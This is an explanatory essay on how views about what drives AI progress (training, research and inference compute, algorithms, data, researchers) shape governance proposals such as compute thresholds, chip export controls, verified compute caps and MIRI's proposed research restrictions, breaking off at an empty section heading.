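# How beliefs about what drives AI progress shape preferred safety strategies

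## The inputs to AI progress and the policies aimed at each

People who work on AI safety disagree about what to do, and also about what makes AI systems better from one year to the next. Some point to the growing supply of computer chips, and others to better algorithms, better data, or AI systems that now do part of the research on their own successors. Each belief is commonly paired with a strategy. People who think chips matter most tend to favor limiting chips, while those who think ideas matter most see less use in that and focus on who may read the research.

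Most of this debate concerns large language models, programs that developers first train to predict text and then train further to answer questions, write code and carry out long tasks. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable models at any given time, known as the "frontier".

### Six inputs

Three of the inputs are kinds of compute, which means both computing operations and the chips that perform them. *Training compute* is the number of operations used to train one model. Developers measure it in FLOP (single arithmetic operations), and training a frontier model takes roughly 10^26 FLOP. Governments target this input with export controls on chips and with compute thresholds, the amounts of training compute above which legal duties or a ban apply.

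*Research compute* is what a developer spends on experiments and development. It matters because many ideas that look good in a small test fail in a large one, and developers can only find out which by running the large test. The policy aimed at it is a cap on the share of a company's chips that may go to making models more capable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) suggests a cap of 15 percent, checked by independent auditors. It presents the cap as a form of pacing, which means deliberately slowing frontier development, but not stopping it, so that safety work can keep up.

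*Inference compute* is the compute a finished model uses when it runs. Letting a model compute for longer on each task improves its results, so a user can buy extra capability after training. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times last year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times. A threshold on training runs doesn't cover inference compute. The policy that does is a compute cap, which limits the total chips or operations an actor may use.

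*Algorithms* are the methods developers use to design, train and run models. Policies aimed at them either restrict research or keep its results secret. Companies already keep results secret for commercial reasons. When METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, studied how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic's stated aim was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

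*Data* is the text, code, worked problems and feedback a model learns from. The policies aimed at it are filtering dangerous material out of training sets, controlling access to the most dangerous datasets, and limiting distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

The last input is the *researchers*, who have the ideas, write the code and interpret the experiments. Until recently all of them were human. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude models "lead" 26 percent of its AI research and development (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The policy aimed at AI systems that do research is to limit how fast automated research can proceed, for instance by requiring a delay before a newly trained model may work on its successor.

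### The standard accounting

To compare the inputs, analysts need a common unit. The usual choice, which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains at length, is effective compute:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is measured against a base year. If training an equally capable model would have taken three times as many operations with the base year's methods as with this year's, efficiency is 3.

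Suppose that in one year a developer's training compute quadruples and its algorithmic efficiency triples. Effective compute then grows 12-fold. Logarithms turn this product into a sum, ln 12 = ln 4 + ln 3, which lets us divide the growth between the two inputs. Compute's share is ln 4 / ln 12, or about 56 percent, and algorithms account for the other 44 percent. Counting doublings gives the same split, since compute doubled twice and efficiency doubled about 1.6 times.

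Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used this kind of accounting for 2014 to 2023 and attributed slightly under two-thirds of the growth to physical compute. Such shares are uncertain because nobody knows the rate of efficiency improvement well. In the Epoch AI post, the writer's best guess is that efficiency now improves about 10-fold a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. If compute grows 4-fold a year, its share is 67 percent at the low end of that interval and 26 percent at the high end.

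A deeper problem is that the formula has only two terms for six inputs. Inference compute is missing, and research compute and researchers appear only indirectly, through whatever they add to efficiency. Analysts don't observe algorithmic efficiency directly. They count the operations, measure how much capability improved, and attribute to "algorithms" whatever the extra operations don't explain. Cleaner or better-targeted data lets a model reach the same level with less compute, so its effect is counted in that residual too. The Epoch AI post tentatively suggests that better data accounts for most of it.

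Distillation can make it hard to separate gains from compute and gains from better algorithms. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the capabilities of the larger model BERT with about 3 percent of BERT's training compute. Analysts normally count only the compute used to train the small model, so a gain that depended on first training the large model looks like a better algorithm.

Some innovation gets counted as growth in compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives the example of the engineering that keeps chips busy as clusters grow. A company has to keep inventing just to hold utilisation steady, but from outside it appears only to have bought more compute. The number of categories is also a choice. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress*, an older study of image classification, counts the quantity of data separately and attributes roughly 45 percent of progress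 to compute, 45 percent to algorithms and 10 percent to data.

The value of each input also depends on the others, so no fixed set of shares can express their contributions. Davidson (2026) illustrates this with invented numbers in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* The same design change might multiply efficiency by 1.1 in a training run of 10^20 FLOP and by 4 in a run of 10^25 FLOP. The larger gain depends on both the algorithm and the compute.

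Researchers and research compute depend on each other. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) writes, "Researchers without compute can't find out which of their ideas work." Without researchers, there is nothing worth running on the compute. Tadepalli uses a model in which the pace of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45, so doubling the number of researchers alone raises the pace by 46 percent, while doubling both inputs doubles it.

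Some inputs to AI progress are parts of other inputs, so a large change in one can have a small effect overall. *My picture of the present in AI* (2026) estimates that, in April 2026, AI tools made engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic as productive as if they worked 1.6 times faster, but made AI progress as a whole only 1.15 to 1.2 times faster. The overall effect is smaller because engineering is only part of research labour, labour is one input to algorithms alongside experiments, and algorithms are one component of progress alongside training compute and data.

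### Three questions in one phrase

The phrase "what drives AI progress" conflates three questions: which input explains past gains, which input would slow progress most if somebody restricted it now, and which inputs anybody can restrict at all.

What has driven AI progress so far depends on whose progress is meant. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 models and attributed 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier to training compute. Over the same period, however, better techniques produced a 50-fold fall in the compute major developers needed to reach a fixed, modest score. Someone worried about what the leading company will build next is therefore asking about a different kind of progress from someone worried about what a small group could soon build cheaply.

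Compute's share of past progress doesn't by itself determine how much a restriction on compute would slow future progress. The effect also depends on how much algorithmic progress relies on compute, since developers need chips for the experiments that produce better algorithms. In the earlier example, a treaty that halved the growth rate of compute would make it double each year instead of quadrupling. If efficiency kept tripling regardless, effective compute would still grow 6 times a year, which in logarithms is 72 percent of the old pace. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) presents a model in which algorithmic progress depends on experimental compute. In that model, halving the growth of a developer's total research and training compute also halves the pace of progress. Effective compute in the example would then grow about 3.5 times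 a year instead of 6, even though compute's historical share is 56 percent in both cases.

Their result assumes that chips, not researchers, are the bottleneck, an assumption they call contestable. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used company data to test whether research labour can substitute for research compute, but two versions of their model gave conflicting results. Another reason to distrust the shares for this purpose is that an input that stayed constant explains none of the growth, however indispensable it is.

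Some inputs are physically easier to control than others. Chips have to be manufactured, shipped and supplied with electricity, and an inspector can count them. A training method may fit in a paragraph, and researchers take it with them when they change jobs. Even with compute, it is hard to police what a company uses it for. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, set three tests for a workable definition of the activity to be restricted. Cutting the activity must slow progress, companies must not be able to escape by relabelling their work, and reasonable experts must mostly agree on what counts. Counting everything an AI company does would pass all three tests, but it would leave the company no spare compute for safety research. Their narrower definition errs on the side of counting too much. Auditing is also difficult.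 Dean and Larsen (2026), in the full version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, concede that basic logging of workloads would not withstand companies determined to cheat, but argue that further measures could hold the error to about 6 percent.

Some proposals limit a result of AI development rather than a particular input. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses a suggestion from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that companies agree on limits tied partly to pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. More compute, better algorithms and better data can all lower this loss, but it does not reflect improvements from the later stage of training.

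### From belief to strategy

Beliefs about what has driven AI progress do not determine a strategy on their own. Mertens and colleagues, for example, believe that compute drives the frontier, and infer that no company or country is likely to stay ahead without superior access to compute. Two governments could agree on the historical record and still respond differently. One that mostly fears losing to a rival could build data centres, while one that mostly fears the technology could cap them.

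The full argument for restricting an input, call it X, looks like this:

1. X produced most of the progress that matters.
2. Restricting X now would slow that progress, because the other inputs could not make up the loss.
3. Some company, government or group of governments can restrict X and check that the restriction holds.
4. Further progress is dangerous enough to justify the cost, and the restriction would take hold before the dangerous capabilities arrive.
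5. Rivals outside the restriction would not catch up fast enough to cancel the benefit.

The conclusion is that X should be restricted. Arguments for publishing research or keeping it secret need similar premises about effects, control, danger and rivals. People argue most readily about premise 1, even though the argument for restriction doesn't need it. If the other four premises are true, the restriction is worth having whatever drove past progress. Premise 1 is useful mainly as evidence for premise 2, and the treaty example shows that this evidence is weak.

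Published arguments often supply only some of the listed premises. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports small-scale experiments in which algorithmic improvements that need no extra compute gave a combined gain of up to 3.5 times. It concludes that hardware restrictions may slow progress but cannot prevent all the gains that come from algorithms. That seems right, but a restriction can be worthwhile without preventing all gains, and whether this one is depends on premises 4 and 5. METR had attributed 80 percent of Anthropic's recent research acceleration to AI. Tadepalli argues that AI's share drops below half after accounting for the research compute the company would have added to match, and in the same sentence he argues that this favours regulating research compute. His recalculation bears on premises 1 and 2, but it leaves open whether auditors could enforce such a rule and what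 competitors outside it would do.

The cause of faster AI progress can determine whether a safety rule applies. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing the risks of its models, contains a threshold for dramatic acceleration. As Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company crosses this threshold when progress runs at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and the cause is plausibly AI doing the research rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs.

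An exchange on the forum LessWrong in December 2026 shows how much the unstated premises matter. Anthropic had just disclosed that most of the models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the user backslashN called this very bad news for international agreements that rely on verifying compute. One of these is Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a verified slowdown by the United States and China. Plan A would make algorithmic advances public, on the assumption that monitors watch every cluster large enough to exploit them. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that it depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need (premise 4). He reasoned that if Anthropic's model Fable 5.0 had taken 3 × 10^26 FLOP and newer methods cut that to a third, a developer would still need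 10^26 FLOP to match it, and more to match the later Fable 5.2. A third user drew the milder conclusion that covert projects would be easier than Plan A's designers had assumed, so the pause could not last as long.

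## Compute as the driver: thresholds, caps and chip export controls

Policies that count chips grew out of an argument about how to do AI research. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods able to use more and more computation had beaten methods built on human knowledge by a large margin. Chess researchers spent years programming an understanding of the game into their machines, but the program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. Go followed the same pattern twenty years later, with programs that also learned by playing against themselves. So did speech recognition and computer vision. Sutton argues that because computation keeps getting cheaper, a method that improves with more of it will eventually overtake one that doesn't.

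He was advising researchers and did not discuss regulation. Ideas still matter under his lesson, because search and learning are algorithms, and somebody had to find versions that kept improving as computing power grew.

The scaling laws put numbers on the lesson. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues reported that a language model's loss, its error in predicting the next word, falls smoothly as developers add compute, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model). The relationship is a power law:

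loss ≈ a × compute^(−b)

Here a and b are constants that researchers fit to past training runs. Every tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by the same percentage, about 11 percent if b is 0.05. Later work changed the shape of the curves but still found strong returns to scale. The laws predict loss much better than they predict particular skills, which can appear suddenly.

Developers acted on the belief that compute drives progress. According to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024), the compute used to train notable models doubled roughly every six months and grew 350-million-fold in 13 years. The compute a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years, which comes to less than 100-fold growth over the same period. Developers made up the difference mainly by buying more chips.

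### Why chips are easier to control than ideas

Sastry and colleagues give two reasons for governing compute and argue for each separately. The first is that frontier models need so much of it. The second is that governments could monitor and restrict it, because it has four properties that the other inputs mostly lack.

Compute is *detectable*. A cluster of 20,000 H100s, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia, draws more than 25 megawatts, and the buildings that house such clusters can cover several football fields. It is *excludable*, because whoever holds a chip can cut off a user's access to it. Nobody can cut off access to a published method, and the US government failed when it tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. Compute is *quantifiable*, since inspectors can count chips and look up how many operations each performs per second. It also comes from a *concentrated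 supply chain*. TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only ASML can build.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares the supply chains for AI chips and nuclear technology. Each item under nuclear export controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in AI chip production have one to three.

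Sastry and colleagues rate the inputs against each other. The ratings are their judgements, not measurements:

| Input | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Made by few suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |

Nothing in this table depends on compute being the main driver of progress. Even if better algorithms had produced most of the recent gains, chips would still be the easiest thing for a government to restrict, as long as developers needed them in large amounts.

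But how easily chips can be controlled depends partly on how much compute dangerous models need. An inspector can find a 25-megawatt cluster but not a few machines in an office. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) concede in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* that as the power and money needed for a given capability fall, compute becomes harder to detect and harder to keep from people. They also point to specialised models such as AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins and took fewer than 10^23 operations to train. A rule strict enough to catch a dangerous model of that size would also catch a great many harmless ones.

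Belfield assumes that growth in compute will continue to drive much of AI progress. He says his proposals would be "much less motivating" if scaling laws failed, algorithms improved significantly or developers learned to spread training across many sites.

### Thresholds as a first filter

The mildest measure is a compute threshold that triggers duties but leaves developers free to train a model of any size. A first estimate of a training run's compute is the number of chips, times the number of weeks they run, times the operations each chip performs in a week. An A100, an older Nvidia chip, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its maximum speed.

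Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the fullest defence of this approach. Compute correlates with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk. Each correlation is loose, so they call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. Its great advantage is that a developer can estimate it before training starts, whereas capability tests need a model to test. A threshold also spares small companies, because large training runs are expensive (roughly $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26, by their 2024 estimate).

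They conclude that a threshold should be an "initial filter". Crossing it brings a model to the regulator's attention, and tests of what the model can do then determine the precautions. EU law already treats online platforms this way, since a platform with 45 million monthly users must assess its systemic risks even if no one has shown that it is harmful. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise rejects using compute to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead.

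Existing laws mostly fit this description. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". Its provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks. The provider must also evaluate the model, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. It may try to show that the model poses no such risk.

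In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Some states have since passed their own laws. California's SB 53, which combines a threshold of 10^26 operations with a revenue test, already requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 15 days. From January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours.

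### Where the filter leaks

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, the computer scientist Sara Hooker (2024) doubts that regulators can learn much about risk from compute. She points to small models that beat much larger ones. Aya 23 8B, for example, easily outperforms BLOOM 176B with about 4.5 percent as many parameters. She attributes much of the recent progress to better data and to optimisation after the main training run. She also complains that no government has explained why it chose a threshold of 10^25 or 10^26, and argues that researchers cannot predict the skills of larger models well enough to justify any exact figure.

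Her examples are weaker than they look, because they compare models by parameter count, while the laws set thresholds in training operations. A small model trained on far more text can use as many operations as a large one. Her complaint about the figures is harder to answer. The best reply in Heim and Koessler is that the most advanced models in 2024 were trained with roughly 10^25 to 10^26 operations. That is a sensible reason to look at those models first, but it doesn't show that models become dangerous at that scale.

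Hooker also warns that the laws define FLOP too loosely. They don't specify, for instance, how to count operations at reduced numerical precision or a training run that a company has split into parts. Another ambiguity, whether to count training done after pre-training, has become more important since she wrote. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, the main run in which a model learns to predict text, because later fine-tuning usually added about 1 percent more compute. But Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, cites a report that xAI used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training when it developed Grok 4. Counting only pre-training would leave out about half of that compute. The EU's approach of adding up all the compute used to enhance a model before release now looks better.

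Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, raised a bigger problem in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). A training threshold ignores inference compute, which can make up for a smaller training run. Ord offers a rule of thumb for combining the two, measured in powers of ten:

effective scale = pre-training + 0.7 × extra inference

A model trained with 10^24 FLOP and given 10,000 (10^4) times the usual inference compute would perform about as well as a model trained with 10^27 FLOP, since the exponents combine as 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8. Its training compute would still be below every threshold in force.

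Two limits keep this from being an easy way around the law. Many techniques for using extra inference stop helping after a certain point, although OpenAI's o3 made use of 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, an earlier small model. Someone also has to pay for the computing on every task. With 100 times the inference per task, the same chips can handle only 1 percent as many tasks. That would seriously handicap a company with millions of customers, but it would matter much less to somebody who needs a single answer about a biological weapon. In the revised version, Ord writes that inference scaling may "complicate" governance by thresholds; he had earlier written of "breaking" it.

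One fix Ord considers is to cover models above 10^26 FLOP and also models above, say, 10^24 FLOP that were trained to use large amounts of inference. Regulators would then have to decide which models meet the second condition, and thresholds would lose some of the simplicity that made them attractive. Counting inference directly would be even harder, because the same model would fall above or below the threshold depending on how a customer used it.

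### Moving the line, or adding a second test

Defenders of thresholds reply that governments can update them. The European Commission may change the EU threshold by delegated act, without a full parliamentary vote. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests regularly convening an expert panel to revise the limits.

A compute threshold is easy to update in principle, but it isn't obvious whether to lower it because algorithms are improving or raise it because the number of large models is growing. In mid-2024 the EU threshold applied to perhaps a handful of models. Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that between 103 and 306 models will exceed it by the end of 2028. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports one proposal to raise the EU threshold to 10^26.

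The disagreement is about what the threshold is for. A regulator who wants to watch the most advanced models should raise the threshold as the frontier advances. One who fears a particular capability, such as help with building a pathogen, should lower it as that capability takes less compute to achieve, and accept that it will apply to more and more companies.

Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with a relative one. Regulators would examine the top 5 to 10 percent of each year's models, ranked on an index of several risk measures. This would guarantee that they had models to inspect every year. But a developer could not know in advance whether its model would be selected, so the rule could not trigger precautions during training. It would also flag the same proportion of models each year, however dangerous that year's models were.

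Combining a threshold with capability tests seems the more promising reply, and Heim and Koessler originally proposed it. It handles false alarms well, since the extra requirements can be lifted from a large model that the tests show to be harmless. But it misses dangerous models below the threshold, because only models above it are tested. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that such cases are unlikely at the frontier, because the leading language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute. That argument is harder to rely on given Anthropic's disclosure that it trained some of its frontier models with less than 10^26 FLOP.

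How much this matters depends on the duty that the threshold triggers. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) defends thresholds for registration, where a mistake means some paperwork for a company and the government learns who is building what. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* criticizes the approach but accepts a threshold as a way to get four large companies talking to the government, though not as the basis for rules that impose real burdens.

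### Caps and monitored data centres

Compute caps may apply to a training run, the chips an actor holds, or research compute. They forbid activity that a threshold would only flag, so companies and governments have a much stronger motive to evade them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* nevertheless argues that compute is a better trigger for a pause than capability tests, because tests cannot cover every risk from an advanced system.

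For domestic enforcement, Belfield proposes that data centres send auditors regular usage reports, and that governments let companies accumulate large numbers of chips only if they submit to oversight. Internationally, an agency modelled on the one that inspects nuclear facilities would certify each country's rules, and countries without certification could not import advanced chips. Access to chips would give countries a reason to join, but only as long as chips are scarce and valuable.

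*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how one government could check that another is respecting a cap on training runs. Inspectors would first locate the chips by visiting declared data centres, counting what is there and installing cameras. They would also track new chips from the factory, which Scher and Thiergart consider more reliable than searching for secret data centres. Inspectors would then rule out facilities that could not support a large run and monitor the rest.

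Monitoring would work much like an audit. Each data centre would keep a record of what its chips did, and inspectors would check samples of it, for example by re-running some of the work on computers that both sides trust. The data centre would pass if the chip hours it couldn't account for were too few to complete a forbidden run. By the A100 figure above, 5,000 such chips at full speed would need about two years to perform 10^26 operations, which would give inspectors plenty of time. Twenty such sites working together would need only about five weeks. Distributed training is therefore a concern in the report, which says inspectors may have to watch even fairly small data centres.

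Another method is to limit the connections between chips. Each chip would have fast links to the others in its group of, say, 128 chips and very slow links to everything else. A group could still run models that answer users' questions, which involves sending small amounts of text, but groups could not efficiently exchange the much larger volumes of data that a distributed training run requires. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could do this with minor changes to existing technology.

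Most of the other methods are years away. Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms for feasibility and found that the ones a treaty would need most are the least mature. Cloud companies' billing records are available now. Software that detects AI training from power use and network traffic has reached 95 percent accuracy, but only where nobody was trying to fool it. By one estimate Ansari cites, tamper-resistant meters on the chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. Meanwhile, existing laws rely on companies to report their own compute.

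Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful than this record might suggest, because access for inspectors can substitute for technology. A government that lets inspectors into its data centres doesn't need a meter on every chip. The obstacle is then political, and they assume a great deal of political will.

### Export controls

Export controls need no such cooperation from the country they target. The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. The rules define restricted chips by performance and also cover chipmaking equipment, including ASML's most advanced lithography machines. As Ansari described them in April 2026, the controls depend on facts that officials cannot check through the controls themselves, such as where a chip ends up after sale, whether it passed through a third country, and whether a restricted company is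 renting equivalent computing power over the internet.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek attracted worldwide attention with strong models that it had reportedly trained at low cost. Many people took this as evidence that chips mattered less than Washington had supposed. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, disagreed that same month in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He wrote that training costs fall all the time and that DeepSeek's results were roughly in line with that trend. In his view, companies spend the savings on training more intelligent models, which are so valuable that total spending keeps rising. He concluded that whoever has the most chips keeps the advantage even as training gets cheaper.

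For example, if an American company has ten times as many chips as a Chinese rival and both adopt a method that triples training efficiency, both can build much better models, but the American company still has ten times the effective compute. Efficiency gains would close the gap only if the rival had better methods than the leader, or if extra compute had stopped improving models. Amodei expects neither, and in a passage that Ord quotes, he treats reinforcement learning as a new thing to scale, which would make it another use for chips.

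This is a good argument about who will lead, but it is much less useful for predicting what everyone else will be able to do. Heim and colleagues explain that greater efficiency reduces the compute needed to reach any fixed level of capability, but that as long as scaling keeps improving models, the most capable ones are likely to come from a few companies that governments can regulate. The analysis of 809 models by Mertens and colleagues is consistent with both points. Amodei's reasoning can therefore reassure a government that wants to stay ahead of China, but not one that fears a particular capability, because the rival in the example still gets that capability later. A lead also doesn't make the leader careful, and a company that is free to use all its chips may be the first to build something dangerous.

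Export controls can still help with safety indirectly. Scher and Thiergart note that the controls concentrate chips in fewer countries, so fewer governments would have to join an agreement. But the controls also give China a reason to build its own supply chain. Critics cite the advanced 7-nanometre chip that Huawei put in its phones in 2023, while others reply that China was seeking independence long before 2022. If China succeeds, the United States and its allies lose much of their power to decide who gets chips. Ansari expects a few manufacturers to dominate production for about as long as it would take to develop and install the on-chip meters that a treaty would need.

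## Algorithms as the driver: restricting research

Limits on chips work only while dangerous models need a lot of chips. Anyone who thinks algorithms are improving quickly has reason to doubt that this will last, and some conclude that governments must restrict AI research too. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, has worked out this position in detail. Its researchers think artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task, would plausibly cause human extinction if it were built before anyone knew how to control it, so they want to prevent it until then.

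*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was an early draft of a moratorium. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues combine a cap on training with a ban on some research. They argue that AI improves through both more computing power and better algorithms, so if governments limit only one, progress will continue through the other. They admit that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea".

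In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks whether governments will still be able to restrain AI if they decide to do so some years from now. He describes four groups of developments, 15 in total, that could remove this option. Governments could lose track of the hardware, for example through smuggling. Training thresholds could stop working, because models need less compute or because developers learn to spread training over many small sites. Somebody could build a model so dangerous that governments would have to control everyone able to run it. Or restraint could become politically impossible, perhaps because the major powers refuse inspections.

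Barnett also rates how hard each development would be to undo. He counts a government turning inspectors away as reversible, because it can let them in later. He rates untracked chips as "difficult" to reverse, and continued algorithmic progress, new paradigms, and the creation or release of a catastrophically dangerous model as "almost impossible". He gives little argument for the rating of algorithms, but there is an obvious one. Police can confiscate smuggled chips, and chips eventually wear out, but no government can make thousands of people forget a training method they have learned.

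None of Barnett's five recommendations for today would slow algorithmic progress. He wants governments to track chips, keep the supply chain concentrated, develop ways to monitor chips, watch what AI systems can do, and talk to each other. He chose measures with few drawbacks today, which rules out a research ban. But if his rating is right, every year of waiting to restrict research uses up some of the time the other measures are meant to gain.

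### How fast a threshold erodes

Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10^26 FLOP to train today, and better algorithms divide that requirement by g every year. After t years the requirement is

10^26 / g^t

The training compute a capability requires must fall by a factor of 10,000 before a run of 10^22 FLOP can achieve it. If the requirement falls by a factor of g each year, this takes 4 / log10(g) years. Barnett cites estimates of g from 3 to 60.

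| Yearly improvement (g) | Years until 10^24 FLOP is enough | Years until 10^22 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| 6 | 2.6 | 5.1 |
| 16 | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| 60 | 1.1 | 2.2 |

The two targets are thresholds in the MIRI draft, which would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and require approval above 10^22. Sixteen H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, can perform 10^22 operations in about a week, so a small company could reach the lower threshold.

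Governments could respond by lowering the thresholds, but they would then have to find ever smaller groups of chips. The draft allows people to keep up to 16 H100s without monitoring. Even at g = 3, the limit would have to fall to about five chips after the first year and two after the second to give the same protection. After the third year, even a single H100 would be too many. Scher and colleagues already expect that finding clusters of fewer than 100 chips could be quite difficult. Eventually ordinary consumer computers would become dangerous, and they say that monitoring those would be wrong even if it were possible.

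Nobody has reached that point. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, an H100 costs $40,000, so a rule about such chips doesn't affect phones and laptops. The largest successful decentralized training run was only about 0.1 percent the scale of a frontier model. But if training a frontier model takes 10^26 FLOP, 0.1 percent of that is 10^23, ten times the level at which the MIRI draft requires approval.

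The calculation assumes that g stays constant and that improvements found in large training runs help small ones just as much, but neither is certain. Progress comes partly in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute requirement 7.2-fold by itself, equivalent to about two years of progress at the slowest rate in the table. A jump like that could make a threshold obsolete with little warning. But some improvements help large runs much more than small ones, so the requirement might fall more slowly as it gets smaller. A treaty that capped compute would probably also slow algorithmic progress by limiting experiments. The bottom rows of the table therefore describe a world with few limits of any kind more accurately than one with a working chip treaty.

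The formula also shows that an imperfect research ban could still add years of delay. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, the requirement falls from 10^26 to 10^22 FLOP in four years. If an imperfect ban cut the rate to twofold a year, the same fall would take about 13 years.

### A new algorithm on modest hardware

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, worries about research for a different reason. He expects superintelligence to come from a new kind of learning algorithm, and he doubts it will need a large data centre.

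His evidence is the human brain, which he treats as an upper bound on the computation that human-level intelligence requires. He uses estimates of how much the brain computes and how much learned information it stores to conclude that one gaming graphics card could probably run a human-level AI at human speed. Scher and colleagues make a similar argument about data. Current models need far more of it than people do, which suggests that much more efficient algorithms are possible.

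One common estimate of the brain's computing speed is 10^15 operations per second, though estimates differ by several powers of ten. Twenty years of learning at that speed would take about 6 × 10^23 operations, which is below the MIRI draft's threshold of 10^24 for a ban. Sixteen H100s, running at the speed the draft assumes, could perform that many in 15 months.

Byrnes thinks the bottleneck in AI progress is the work of researchers who experiment with toy models and publish what they find. He expects that once they develop the new paradigm, tens of thousands of groups will be able to train a superintelligence from scratch. A treaty limited to monitoring large data centres would then miss the important work.

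The brain shows that such an algorithm is possible, but it is very little evidence of how close anyone is to finding one. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce brains, and AI researchers have so far made most of their progress with methods that use enormous amounts of compute. The MIRI proposal doesn't depend on Byrnes being right, because ordinary progress at the rates in the table would also make a fixed threshold ineffective, though more slowly and with more warning.

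### What the MIRI draft would restrict

The agreement would begin with the United States and China, each with a veto. Its ban on new training runs above 10^24 FLOP is severe, since DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took about three times that. Scher and colleagues set the limit low partly as a buffer against algorithmic progress. Models built before the agreement could stay in use and receive up to 10^23 FLOP of further training.

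The draft would require any set of more than 16 chips to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so a secret run at the banned scale would be possible but impractical. This part of the draft depends most on algorithms not improving. If they do, later two-year runs on 16 chips would produce better models.

The research restrictions cover better methods for training general-purpose AI, and ways to spread training over unmonitored sites or otherwise evade the thresholds. They also cover advances in making AI chips and designing more efficient ones, because a data centre with efficient chips uses less electricity and is easier to hide. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would stay legal as long as it didn't advance general capabilities. An international office would sort restricted research into "controlled"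 work, which may continue under supervision, and "prohibited" work, which nobody may fund, teach or publish.

The proposal enforces its research restrictions partly through a list of approved training techniques. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP may use only techniques on the list, and American and Chinese inspectors must read the code and approve each run in writing before it starts. An unfamiliar method in the code would be evidence of forbidden research. Anyone who secretly discovered a better algorithm would also be unable to use it legally at scale.

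### Deciding what counts, and catching people who do it

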